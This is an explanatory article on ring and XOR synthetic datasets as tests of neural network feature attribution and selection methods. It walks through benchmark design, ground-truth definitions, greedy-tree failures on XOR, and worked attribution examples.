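# Ring and XOR targets as tests of whether neural networks use the features that explanations name

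## What are ring and XOR targets, and what are they used to test?

Ring and XOR targets are rules for labelling small artificial datasets. Researchers use them to check methods that explain the predictions of neural networks. A researcher picks two input features, lets those two alone decide the label, adds many columns of random numbers, and trains a network on the result. An explanation method passes the test if it picks out the two features that decided the label. (XOR is short for "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

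Passemiers, Folco and colleagues built a typical pair of such tasks in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024). Each dataset is a table with 1,000 rows, one for each data point, and a column for each feature. Every entry is a random number between 0 and 1. In the ring task, the first two columns give a point's position in a square. The point is labelled positive if it lies in a ring-shaped band around the middle of the square, and negative if it lies in the hole or out towards the corners. The band is sized so that half of the points are positive. The other columns are decoys, which play no part in the rule and are independent of the label. The easiest version has no decoys and the hardest has 2,046, which gives it more than twice as many features as data points.

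The XOR task uses the same kind of table but a different rule. A point is positive when exactly one of its first two features is above one half, and negative otherwise, so the positive points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters of the square.

The target is the rule that assigns the labels, and the relevant features are those that appear in it. A trained classifier has its own rule, and its decision boundary is the line or surface where its answer changes between negative and positive. The boundary of a perfect classifier is two nested circles for the ring and a cross for XOR.

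A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result. Training shapes the network's boundary by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the errors on a set of labelled examples. The standard network of Passemiers and colleagues has only two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 16 units each. Even a small network can partly memorise its examples, so they split the data into six parts, trained on five, measured performance on the sixth, and repeated this until each part had been left out once.

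After training, a feature attribution method takes the network and one input and scores each feature for its part in that prediction. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) describe the simplest method, which is to alter one feature, run the network again and use the difference between the two outputs as the score. Other methods use the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes when the feature changes slightly. For a photograph, where the features are pixels, people usually display the scores as colours in a picture called a heatmap or saliency map.

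Feature selection methods instead pick or rank the features that matter for the label over a whole dataset, and some don't use a network. To compare the two kinds of method, Passemiers and colleagues averaged the absolute attribution scores over the held-out points, which gives one ranking of the features. They then counted how many of the *p* relevant features appeared in the top *p* places. With two relevant features among 2,048, a random ranking would find about 0.1% of them on average.

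### Three sets of features

That percentage is an unreliable measure of the explanation method because the test involves three sets of features: those in the target, those the trained network uses, and those the explanation names. The network uses a feature if the feature's value affects its output, whether or not the feature is relevant. The researcher wrote the target and can print the explanation, but has no list of the features the network uses, which can differ from both.

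The target and the network can depend on different features. Among two thousand columns of noise, a few will happen to be higher for the positive points in a sample of a thousand. Relying on these columns can lower the training error, so the network's output may come to depend on one of them, say decoy 7, which then counts as a used feature although it isn't in the target. The disagreement can also arise without such chance correlations. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes an artificial dataset of several clusters, whose designers had declared one of the two features unimportant for one cluster. The network trained on it used that feature to form the part of its decision boundary nearest the cluster.

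The features a network uses can also differ from those an explanation names, even when the function is trivial. Suppose a network computes OR, so that its output is on when at least one of two inputs is on, and suppose both inputs are on. Switching off either input alone doesn't change the output, so an attribution method that switches off one input at a time gives both a score of zero, even though the network uses both. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses the same OR function to criticize a popular way of grading attributions, which deletes the top-scoring features in turn and tracks the prediction. Whichever input is deleted first looks useless, because the other keeps the output on.

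The percentage compares the explanation only with the target. Say a network has trained on XOR and the attribution method ranks the first relevant feature and decoy 7 as the top two. The score is 50%. If the network's output changes more with decoy 7 than with the second relevant feature, the method described the network correctly and the network is at fault. If the network ignores decoy 7, the method is at fault. The score is the same in both cases, which Akhavan Rahnama calls the "blame problem". Errors can also cancel out, because a method that names the two relevant features scores 100% even if the network relied on something else.

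There are two standards of correctness, and much of the disagreement over these tests comes from switching between them. The data-level ground truth is the set of features relevant to the task, which researchers know because they built the task by hand. The model-level ground truth is the set of features that the trained network uses. An explanation is faithful if it matches the model-level ground truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make the same distinction between the process that generated the data and the model's behaviour. They judge explanations against the model's behaviour, even where the model relies on spurious correlations. A poor model still has a model-level ground truth. One of their classifiers reached only 0.63 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, but they could still establish what affected its output by removing parts of the input and recording the change.

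(The word "set" flatters the situation a little. Training seldom leaves a weight at exactly zero, so almost every input moves the output by some minute amount. In practice the question is which features move it enough to matter.)

Even if the model-level ground truth is the one that counts, tests use the data-level ground truth because it is available without extra work. Akhavan Rahnama points out that if anyone could read the correct scores off a model, it would not be a black box or need an explanation method. The data-level ground truth is a decent substitute as long as the network has learned the target. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), which also tests explanations on simple known functions, warns that the comparison becomes unsafe when the model fits the data imperfectly or when there are so many inputs that quite different models fit equally well.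 A ring target with 2,046 decoy inputs is at risk of both problems. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small tests for attribution methods, relies on the ground truth of artificial data only when the model is also built by hand.

### Why build the task by hand

On real data neither ground truth is available. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-ray images, some from a general hospital and some from a specialised cancer centre that adds a small timestamp to the corner of its images. Most of the cancer cases come from the cancer centre, so the timestamp predicts cancer. The network may use the timestamp, or it may ignore it and rely on the tissue, as a doctor would. A good attribution method should highlight the timestamp only if the network uses it, but someone who has only the images and the trained network does not know whether it does. People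 use attribution methods to find artefacts they have not thought of, so they have no list of correct answers to check the results against.

Experts cannot supply the correct explanation either. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) objects to treating an outline of the bird in a photograph as the correct explanation, because the network may have classified the picture partly by its background. The same problem arises with medical records. Zhou and colleagues mention an evaluation that compared a cancer model's attributions with scientific knowledge, and reply that a model can predict well from other signals. Agreement with human judgement shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

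Judging heatmaps by eye is also risky because people easily find meaning in pictures. In the preprint of their benchmark, *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023), Passemiers and colleagues said their motive was concern about "apophenic biases", the habit of seeing patterns in noise. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) offers some evidence for this concern. Researchers showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked which of two concepts had mattered more to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This was one small experiment with two kinds of map, so the 52% may not apply more widely.

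Researchers can also read their own expectations into explanations. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that, while preparing a study of text explanations, the researchers noticed they had been rating a map highly whenever it highlighted the words they would have chosen. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critique of saliency maps for game-playing systems, quotes a published interpretation that a network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would prove such an interpretation wrong.

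When a table's columns are random, people can't judge an explanation by whether it looks plausible, because they have no prior reason to think that column 914, for example, should matter. The researcher can instead count how many of the relevant columns a method identifies. Passemiers and colleagues also shuffled the columns before each training run, so that no method could do well merely by favouring the first positions.

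### Where the XOR test came from

XOR was a famous test of neural networks long before anyone used it to test explanations. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early kind of network. The simplest version, the single-layer perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. It cannot represent XOR. Suppose it could, with inputs of 0 or 1 and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. It must output 1 when only one input is on, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. It must output 0 when both are off, so *t* ≥ 0. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the perceptron outputs 1 when both inputs are on, but XOR requires 0. In the picture of the square, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

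Adding one hidden unit fixes this. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) show a network whose hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on. When on, each input adds 1 to the output unit's sum and the hidden unit subtracts 2. The output unit fires if the sum is above 0.5, so it fires when one input is on (a sum of 1) but not when both are (1 + 1 − 2 = 0).

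Minsky and Papert knew that a network with hidden units could compute XOR. Their deeper results concerned parity, the extension of XOR to many inputs, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, works through the proof that a machine with one hidden layer can compute parity only if at least one hidden unit connects to every input. Many readers took Minsky and Papert's book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, but Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, that it had really demonstrated "something much less than this". In 1969 the field lacked a dependable way to *learn* the weights of hidden units, and Rumelhart and colleagues later offered a training procedure for them. The difference between what a network can represent and what training finds matters again when the two XOR features are mixed with a thousand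 decoys.

XOR is also difficult for feature selection because neither feature carries any information about the label on its own, so a method that scores features one at a time misses both. Parity is harder still, since with ten random on/off inputs, any nine of them give no information about the label. Some older selection algorithms do consider features jointly. Relief, for instance, takes a data point, finds its nearest neighbour with the same label and its nearest neighbour with the other label, and raises the scores of features that differ between the point and the neighbour with the other label.

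The 2003 feature selection challenge at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, included an artificial dataset, MADELON, with 20 relevant features. The list of those features is not public, so when Passemiers and colleagues used MADELON in their comparison, they could not check whether each method had found them. They could only keep each method's top 20 features and measure how well another classifier predicted from those.

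In later tests of explanations, the features that determine the label are known. Akhavan Rahnama describes a widely used group of these tests, each with ten random features. In one, the label is the XOR of two features. In another, called "orange skin", the label depends on the sum of the squares of four features, much as the ring label depends on distance from the centre in two dimensions. The design has changed little since. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which presents a system for turning trained networks into logical rules, also uses ten random features. It rounds the first two to 0 or 1 and takes their XOR as the label, and a harder variant adds a third feature.

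## What does each shape demand of a learner?

Passemiers and colleagues built four of their datasets from three parts: a ring, an XOR and a sum. Each part is an inequality. The ring part is

|√((*X*₀ − 0.5)² + (*X*₁ − 0.5)²) − 0.35| ≤ *w*

The square root is the point's distance from the centre of the square, 0.35 is the radius of the circle along the middle of the band, and *w* is half the band's width. In the RING dataset *w* is 0.1151, so the positive points lie between 0.235 and 0.465 from the centre. The XOR part is

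(*X*₂ − 0.5)(0.5 − *X*₃) ≥ *c*

When *c* is 0, this is the rule of the plain XOR dataset, where the two features are the first two columns, *X*₀ and *X*₁. The sum part is

*X*₄ + *X*₅ + ε ≥ *s*

where ε is random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2.

In the combined datasets, RING+XOR and RING+XOR+SUM, a point is positive if it satisfies at least one part, so a point that misses the ring can still be positive through the XOR. With the original thresholds, three quarters of the points in RING+XOR would be positive. To keep the classes equal in size, Passemiers and colleagues made each part harder to satisfy as they added more parts. The percentages below give the share of points that satisfy each part on its own.

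| Dataset | Ring half-width *w* | XOR cutoff *c* | Sum cutoff *s* | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RING | 0.1151 (51%) | – | – | 2 |
| XOR | – | 0 (50%) | – | 2 |
| RING+XOR | 0.0704 (31%) | 0.0337 (30%) | – | 4 |
| RING+XOR+SUM | 0.0479 (21%) | 0.0598 (21%) | 1.4074 (20%) | 6 |

(The paper's running text also mentions a cutoff of 0.5 for the sum. That would make nearly all points positive, so 1.4074, from the numbered formula, must be the real one.)

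The ring is harder than XOR for a neural network to represent. The benchmark's standard network computes a piecewise linear function, so its boundary consists of straight segments and has to approximate the ring's two circles with polygons, while XOR needs only two crossing lines. However, XOR is much harder than the ring for methods that look for relevant features one at a time.

### How much one feature tells

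In the RING dataset, the chance of a positive label given only *X*₀ is the length of the vertical line at *X*₀ that lies inside the band, because the other feature is uniform between 0 and 1. At the centre, where *X*₀ is 0.5, the line crosses the band twice and about 0.46 of it is inside. The share rises to about 0.80 at a distance of 0.235 from the centre, where the line just touches the edge of the hole. It then falls, reaching 0 at 0.465, beyond which the line misses the ring. A point with *X*₀ = 0.98 is therefore negative whatever its other feature is.

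In the XOR dataset, half of the points are positive at every value of *X*₀. A point with *X*₀ = 0.1 is positive when *X*₁ is above 0.5, and a point with *X*₀ = 0.9 is positive when *X*₁ is below 0.5, each of which happens half the time.

Mutual information puts a number on this single-feature signal. As Vergara and Estévez (2015) explain in *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information*, it builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a label *Y* is

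*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

which is 1 bit when the two classes are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. The mutual information between a feature and the label is the average drop in entropy on learning the feature:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

The mutual information between a feature and the label is zero exactly when the two are independent. Each relevant feature alone gives about 0.13 bit of information about the label for RING and 0 for XOR. For both targets, the two features together give the full 1 bit.

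A linear method cannot detect the ring's 0.13 bit of information. The share of positives is the same at equal distances on either side of the centre, so *X*₀ averages 0.5 in both classes. Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, so it can find ring features one at a time.

XOR patterns also occur outside artificial data. *Uncovering feature interdependencies in high-noise environments with stepwise lookahead decision forests* (Donick and Lera, 2021) gives the example of fruit flies, in which females survive only if the gene *Sxl* is active and males only if it is not. If the gene were active in half the flies of each sex, neither sex nor the gene would predict survival on its own. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) builds this property into a test dataset based on products of feature pairs, where each feature alone has zero mutual information with the label.

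In the combined targets, each XOR feature carries a little information about the label on its own. Joining XOR to something else with "or" does not by itself cause this. In Vergara and Estévez's example, the label is *x*₁ OR (*x*₂ XOR *x*₃), with on/off features, and *x*₂ and *x*₃ still have zero information individually. The cause in RING+XOR is the raised cutoff. A point with *X*₂ close to one half can never satisfy the XOR part, because the product in the formula is too small, so it is positive only if it lies in the ring, which happens 31% of the time. When *X*₂ is close to 0 or 1, the chance of a positive label is about 61%. Each XOR feature therefore carries about 0.03 bit alone. This is a small amount, but it makes a good result on the XOR half of RING+XOR weaker evidence that a method can detect interactions than the same result on plain XOR.

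### A decision tree's first cut

Decision trees make the difference between the two shapes easy to see. A tree classifies a point through a chain of yes/no questions, each about one feature, such as whether *X*₀ is above 0.3. The usual method for growing a tree, CART ("classification and regression trees"), tries every feature and every cut point, keeps the cut that leaves the two sides purest, and then repeats this within each side. A common measure of impurity, which Donick and Lera use, is the Gini score 2*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the share of positives. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group, and CART minimises its average over the two sides, weighted by their size. The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best cut now regardless of which cuts could follow.

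On RING, the best first cut separates a thin strip at one edge of the square, for example at *X*₀ = 0.06. About 8% of the points in the strip are positive, against 53% of the rest, and the weighted Gini score falls only slightly, from 0.500 to 0.477. But among 1,000 points, the strip would hold about 60, of which 5 would be positive, while a strip of the same size on a decoy would have around 30 positives. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large, even among two thousand decoys. Later cuts can trim the other edges and then isolate the hole.

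Almost any split on a ring feature raises purity, though Passemiers and colleagues write that every split does. The exceptions are a cut at exactly 0.5, where the two halves of the ring are mirror images, and cuts near 0.28 and 0.72, where the two sides happen to have equal shares of positives. CART searches for the best cut, so these exceptions don't matter in practice.

On XOR, no single cut on either feature even partly separates the classes. If *X*₀ is cut at 0.25, points on the left are positive when *X*₁ is above 0.5, so half of them are positive. On the right, points with *X*₀ between 0.25 and 0.5 are positive when *X*₁ is high, and those above 0.5 are positive when *X*₁ is low, so again half are positive. The Gini score stays at 0.5, as it does for every other cut on either feature, so the ideal first cut, at 0.5, scores no better than a cut on a decoy.

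In a finite sample the shares are never exactly equal, so CART will choose some cut, but which one depends on chance. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) analyses the case with only the two XOR features and no decoys. The first greedy cut lands at random, and the second falls at one half on the other feature. A tree with two levels of cuts could classify the data perfectly, but the greedy one almost never does. When there are decoys, the cut that looks best by chance is probably on one of them. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) constructs an XOR case in which the first greedy cut is on a noise feature. If all features were equally likely to be chosen, the chance that the first cut is on a relevant one would be one in four with 8 features and about one in a thousand with 2,048.

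One lucky cut is enough for the tree to start learning. After the cut at *X*₀ = 0.25, the points on the left are positive exactly when *X*₁ is above one half. *X*₁ is also informative on the right, where two thirds of the points with low *X*₁ are positive, compared with one third of those with high *X*₁. But each feature becomes informative only after a cut on the other. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) call this a "marginal signal bottleneck" in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* and prove how severe it is.

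Their setting has *d* features, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the XOR target is the product *x*₁*x*₂. Even when the labels contain no noise, a greedy tree needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with *d* to reach a low error. The same is true of random forests, which average the predictions of many greedy trees grown on random resamples of the data. The best possible tree would need a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of *d*, so the data contain enough information but the greedy search misses it. Tan and colleagues also identify which targets escape this problem. When a target is written as a sum of products of features, greedy trees usually succeed if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. The function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ meets this condition, but XOR does not, because its only product adds two features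 at once.

Each training step adjusts a neural network's weights on all the features together, rather than choosing one feature at a time. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a network with one hidden layer can learn XOR from a number of samples roughly proportional to *d*. That is far fewer than exponential growth would require, but still many more than logarithmic growth would. The proof also relies on a fresh batch of examples at every training step, which a fixed table of 1,000 rows does not provide. Consistent with this account, Passemiers and colleagues found that random forests did very well on the ring but much less well on XOR, where the networks outperformed them.

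The weak signal in RING+XOR also helps trees a little. If a tree first splits on *X*₂ a third of the way across its range, about 58% of the points on one side are positive and 48% on the other, compared with 50% on both sides in plain XOR.

### Looking ahead

The obvious remedy is to judge a cut by what can follow it. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART*. They force each candidate cut in turn, grow an ordinary greedy tree on both sides of it, and keep the cut whose finished tree has the lowest error. On XOR, the cut at *X*₀ = 0.5 then has by far the lowest error, because the next cuts, on *X*₁, separate the classes completely. This method requires growing two new trees for every candidate cut at every step. To save time, they also train a second model to predict how good the finished tree would be without growing it.

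Donick and Lera use a more limited form. Their trees choose three cuts together, the first cut and the next one on each side of it, and a forest averages many such trees. They tested it on 2,000 points with two XOR features and six decoys. They flipped labels at random so that each label obeyed the XOR rule with probability ρ, which makes the target clean at ρ = 1 and pure noise at ρ = 0.5. They trained on three quarters of the points, measured accuracy on the rest, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

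The look-ahead forest was clearly ahead when the labels were partly noisy, especially at higher noise levels. With clean labels it was barely better than an ordinary random forest, if at all, and with pure noise every method was at chance (50%). Donick and Lera also counted how often each forest cut on each feature. The look-ahead forest cut on the XOR features much more consistently, while the greedy methods often cut on the decoys.

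The experiment had only eight features, which helps explain why the result with clean labels differs from what the proof by Tan and colleagues might suggest. With so few features, trees in a greedy forest will fairly often cut on one of the two relevant features by chance, and each tree that does can then use the other. Looking ahead would probably have a larger advantage with hundreds of decoys, but the search would also require much more computation. There are 8³ = 512 ways to assign eight features to three cuts and more than eight billion ways to assign 2,048.

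Look-ahead has a mixed record on ordinary data. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work in which looking one level ahead sometimes produced larger or less accurate trees. They prove that their full procedure never has a higher training error than CART, for unpruned trees under the same stopping rules. The proof does not extend to new data, and a more thorough search has more chances to fit noise. The possible gain depends on the target. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves that trees that look ahead come close to perfect accuracy on some specially built data, while a greedy tree stays close to 50%.

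### Adding features or removing them

The same problem affects feature selection methods that aren't based on trees. In *Learning Non-Linear Feature Maps*, Athanasakis, Shawe-Taylor and Fernandez-Reyes (2013) made an XOR dataset with 300 samples and 100 features, two of them relevant. They tested several methods, including FoHSIC, a greedy forward selection that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most increases a measure of dependence between the chosen features and the label. A classifier trained on its selection was 52.0% accurate, which is close to chance. The paper says that the method "completely fails" to identify the two features. Its selections did contain 36.7% of the relevant features on average, but they typically included 53 features, and a random draw of that size would contain 53% of the relevant ones on average.

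BaHSIC uses the same measure in the opposite direction, starting with all 100 features and removing the least useful. Each XOR feature has its partner present from the beginning, so the measure detects that removing either one destroys the signal. BaHSIC kept exactly the two relevant features in every run, and the classifier reached 95.7%.

Two decades earlier, *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) reported an even starker result. They trained a greedy tree algorithm on 100 examples to predict the parity of five on/off features, with five random features mixed in. The error was 50%. They then removed features step by step, each time testing how well the tree predicted without each one, and the error fell to 0%.

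### What "relevant" means when one feature says nothing

An XOR feature has zero mutual information with the label, but the label is impossible to predict without it. A definition of relevance has to account for both facts. In *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, Kohavi and John (1997) reject the simplest definition, which counts a feature as relevant if knowing its value changes the probability of the label. They reject it because it makes every feature of a parity target irrelevant. They propose two degrees of relevance, both defined in terms of the best possible classifier given full knowledge of the probabilities.

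A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone, while keeping all the others, makes that ideal classifier worse. In symbols, with *S* for all the other features, there must be some values for which

*p*(*Y* | *X*, *S*) ≠ *p*(*Y* | *S*)

A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adding it to some smaller set of features would help. A feature is irrelevant if it is neither strongly nor weakly relevant.

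Both XOR features are strongly relevant, since removing either one lowers the ideal classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%. The ring features are also strongly relevant, but removing one lowers accuracy only to about 64%. Vergara and Estévez express strong relevance in terms of information, so that a strongly relevant feature must add information about the target beyond what all the other features give. An XOR feature gives 0 bits alone and 1 bit once its partner is known.

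Weak relevance arises when features duplicate each other's information. Kohavi and John illustrate it with Correlated XOR, a dataset with five on/off features. The label is *X*₁ XOR *X*₂, *X*₄ is always the opposite of *X*₂, and *X*₅ is always the opposite of *X*₃. *X*₁ is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. *X*₂ and *X*₄ are only weakly relevant because a classifier needs just one of them, and *X*₃ and *X*₅ are irrelevant. Since the rule could use *X*₄ instead of *X*₂, even the person who wrote it can't say that a network ought to use *X*₂.

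In the ring and XOR datasets the features are all independent, so this ambiguity cannot arise. Every feature in the target is strongly relevant and every decoy is irrelevant, so the data-level ground truth is a single definite list. But that list gives what an ideal classifier needs, and a real learner may do best with a different set of features. Kohavi and John give the example of the target (*X*₁ AND *X*₂) OR *X*₃, in which all three features are strongly relevant. If a learner can only join features with AND, its best rule is *X*₃ alone, which is right in seven cases out of eight, and adding another feature makes it worse.

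### What the sum adds

The third part of RING+XOR+SUM adds features that a linear method can detect. A higher *X*₄ makes the sum more likely to pass its cutoff, so the share of positive labels rises from about 38% when *X*₄ is near 0 to about 74% when it is near 1. Passemiers and colleagues included such features because many features in real data have a roughly linear relation to the label. Because of the noise term, no classifier can be perfect on this dataset, even with all six relevant features and no decoys.

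The sum both helps and hinders a greedy learner. A cut in the middle of *X*₄ leaves 40% positives on one side and 60% on the other, which lowers the Gini score more than four times as much as the best first cut on a ring feature in the same dataset, so the tree tends to cut on the sum features first. Each cut divides the data, leaving fewer points in each group for finding the ring and the XOR.

Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of competition in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*. Their target is a number instead of a class:

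*Y* = 10(*X*₁ − 0.5)(*X*₂ − 0.5) + *X*₃ + *X*₄ + *X*₅ + *X*₆ + noise

The product behaves like XOR in that neither of its features affects the average of *Y* by itself. The other four features each have a linear effect. With 500 samples, a carefully tuned random forest had a mean squared error of 0.518. Blum and colleagues compared it with two kinds of forest designed for interactions. Interaction Forests, which had an error of 0.151, can divide the data along two features in a single step, even into the two pairs of opposite quarters that make up an XOR. Random Split Random Forests, which had an error of 0.195, make a random cut before each greedy one and keep the best of many such pairs, so the first cut can use a feature that a greedy search would overlook.

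Even with a million samples, the ordinary forest had a larger error than either alternative had with 5,000. The linear features always gave a better next cut than *X*₁ or *X*₂, so the trees seldom captured the product. Donick and Lera found a milder effect when they replaced their six decoys with features that had a weak linear relation to the label. The greedy methods improved slightly, because the new features were themselves predictive. The look-ahead forest still clearly outperformed them, but by a smaller margin.

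## What do attribution methods report when the function is known exactly?

A researcher can test an attribution method on its own by applying it to a known formula instead of a trained network. The formula shows which features affect the output, so any mistake in the explanation comes from the method rather than from what a network learned.

The formula has to give a graded score instead of a bare label, because a label that jumps from negative to positive has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. For XOR, take the two features of Passemiers and colleagues and rescale them to run from −1 to 1, with 0 in the middle. The score

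*f* = −*x*₀*x*₁

is positive exactly when the two features have opposite signs, which is the XOR rule.

### Five attribution methods

Saliency is the size of the gradient:

|∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|

It ignores whether the output goes up or down. Input×gradient keeps the sign and multiplies by the feature's value:

*x*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a measure of sensitivity into a measure of contribution, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Their example is a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which correctly show that the output is far more sensitive to the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into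 the second, the products correctly show that the first contributes 105,000 and the second only 10,000.

A contribution is always relative to something. The baseline is the reference input that stands for absent features, written *x*′ below. Ablation sets one feature to its baseline value and records the change in the output:

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*ᵢ replaced by *x*′ᵢ)

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

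(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way along the line. The scores of all the features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. For images, the paper suggests a black picture as the baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The features join an initially empty team one at a time, and each feature's score is the change in the output when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With *d* features, the formula is

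φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. Shapley values are also complete. SHAP is the usual name for this method when people apply it to models.

A function can't run with a feature missing, so *v* needs a rule for filling in absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three such rules. The absent features can stay at a fixed baseline, take random values from the data, or take random values only from data points that match the input on the features that are present. The two random versions agree when the features are independent, as they are in ring and XOR datasets.

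### XOR at one point

At the point (0.8, −0.5) the XOR score is 0.4, so the label is positive. With a baseline of zero for both features, the five methods give these scores:

| Method | *x*₀ | *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Input×gradient | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ablation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient for *x*₀ is −*x*₁, or 0.5, and the gradient for *x*₁ is −*x*₀, or −0.8. Each feature's saliency is the absolute value of the other feature, so the feature with the smaller absolute value gets the larger score. Multiplying each gradient by its feature gives 0.4 for both.

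Ablation also gives each feature credit for the entire output, 0.4, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero. Shapley values divide that credit. The first feature added changes nothing, since the other is still at zero, and the second adds 0.4. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each averages 0.2. Integrated gradients also gives each feature 0.2. For *x*₀, the gradient grows steadily from 0 to 0.5 along the line from the baseline, so it averages 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

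All five methods identify both features, but no single row of the table shows that the features act only together. The function 0.5*x*₀ − 0.8*x*₁ − 0.4 adds the features' separate effects, yet at this point it has the same output as the XOR score and the same saliency, input×gradient and ablation scores. Another sum, 0.25*x*₀ − 0.4*x*₁, has the same output as the XOR score at both the point and the baseline, and the same integrated gradients and Shapley values.

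Comparing methods reveals the interaction. The ablation scores add up to 0.8, but the output differs from its baseline value by only 0.4. If the function were a plain sum, the two numbers would be equal. With many features, the mismatch would not show which ones interact. Researchers need methods that score pairs or groups of features to find that out.

The scores also depend on the baseline, and a baseline that seems neutral in one set of units may be extreme in another. In the original units, where features run from 0 to 1, a baseline of zero is the corner (−1, −1) of the rescaled square. From that corner, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give *x*₀ a score of 1.35 and *x*₁ a score of 0.05. *x*₁ now looks almost irrelevant, although the function and the point are the same as before. This happens because *x*₀ changes sign between the corner and the point, so the gradient for *x*₁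 is positive for part of the way and negative for the rest, and the two parts nearly cancel.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes no sense until someone states the assumptions behind each. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ranking. For XOR, though, the question "does this feature affect the output?" has a clear answer, and a score of 0.05 next to 1.35 conveys it poorly.

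### A ring at one point

For the ring, measure both features from the centre of the square, let ρ be the radius of the circle along the middle of the band, and use the score

*f* = −(*x*₀² + *x*₁² − ρ²)²

The score reaches its maximum of 0 on the circle and falls inside and outside it. A point is positive if its score is above a cutoff slightly below 0.

At the point (ρ, 0), on the circle directly to the right of the centre, saliency and input×gradient both give each feature a score of zero. The gradient for each feature is −4*x*ᵢ(*x*₀² + *x*₁² − ρ²), and the bracket is zero everywhere on the circle, where the function reaches its maximum. Both methods depend on the gradient, so they give zero scores at all the points that fit the target best.

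This result depends partly on the choice of score. A score with a sharp ridge, such as the negative of the distance to the circle, labels points in much the same way but keeps a nonzero slope right up to the ridge. Just beside (ρ, 0), its gradient has size 1 for *x*₀ but is still 0 for *x*₁, because the circle runs vertically there and a small vertical step barely changes the distance to it.

Integrated gradients also gives *x*₁ a score of zero. With the centre as the baseline, the output rises from −ρ⁴ to 0, and *x*₀ gets the whole difference. *x*₁ is zero at both ends of the line from the baseline to the point, so the factor (*x*₁ − *x*′₁) is zero whatever the gradient is. Ablation and Shapley values with the same baseline give the same result. But *x*₁ affects the label. In the RING dataset, where ρ is 0.35 and the outer edge of the band is at 0.465, moving *x*₁ by about 0.31 in either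 direction takes the point out of the band.

The zero follows from a property that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* presents as an advantage. When the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, as this point and the centre differ only in *x*₀, a complete method must give that feature the entire difference in output. This is a reasonable explanation of why the point scores higher than the centre, but it is misleading about which features the label depends on.

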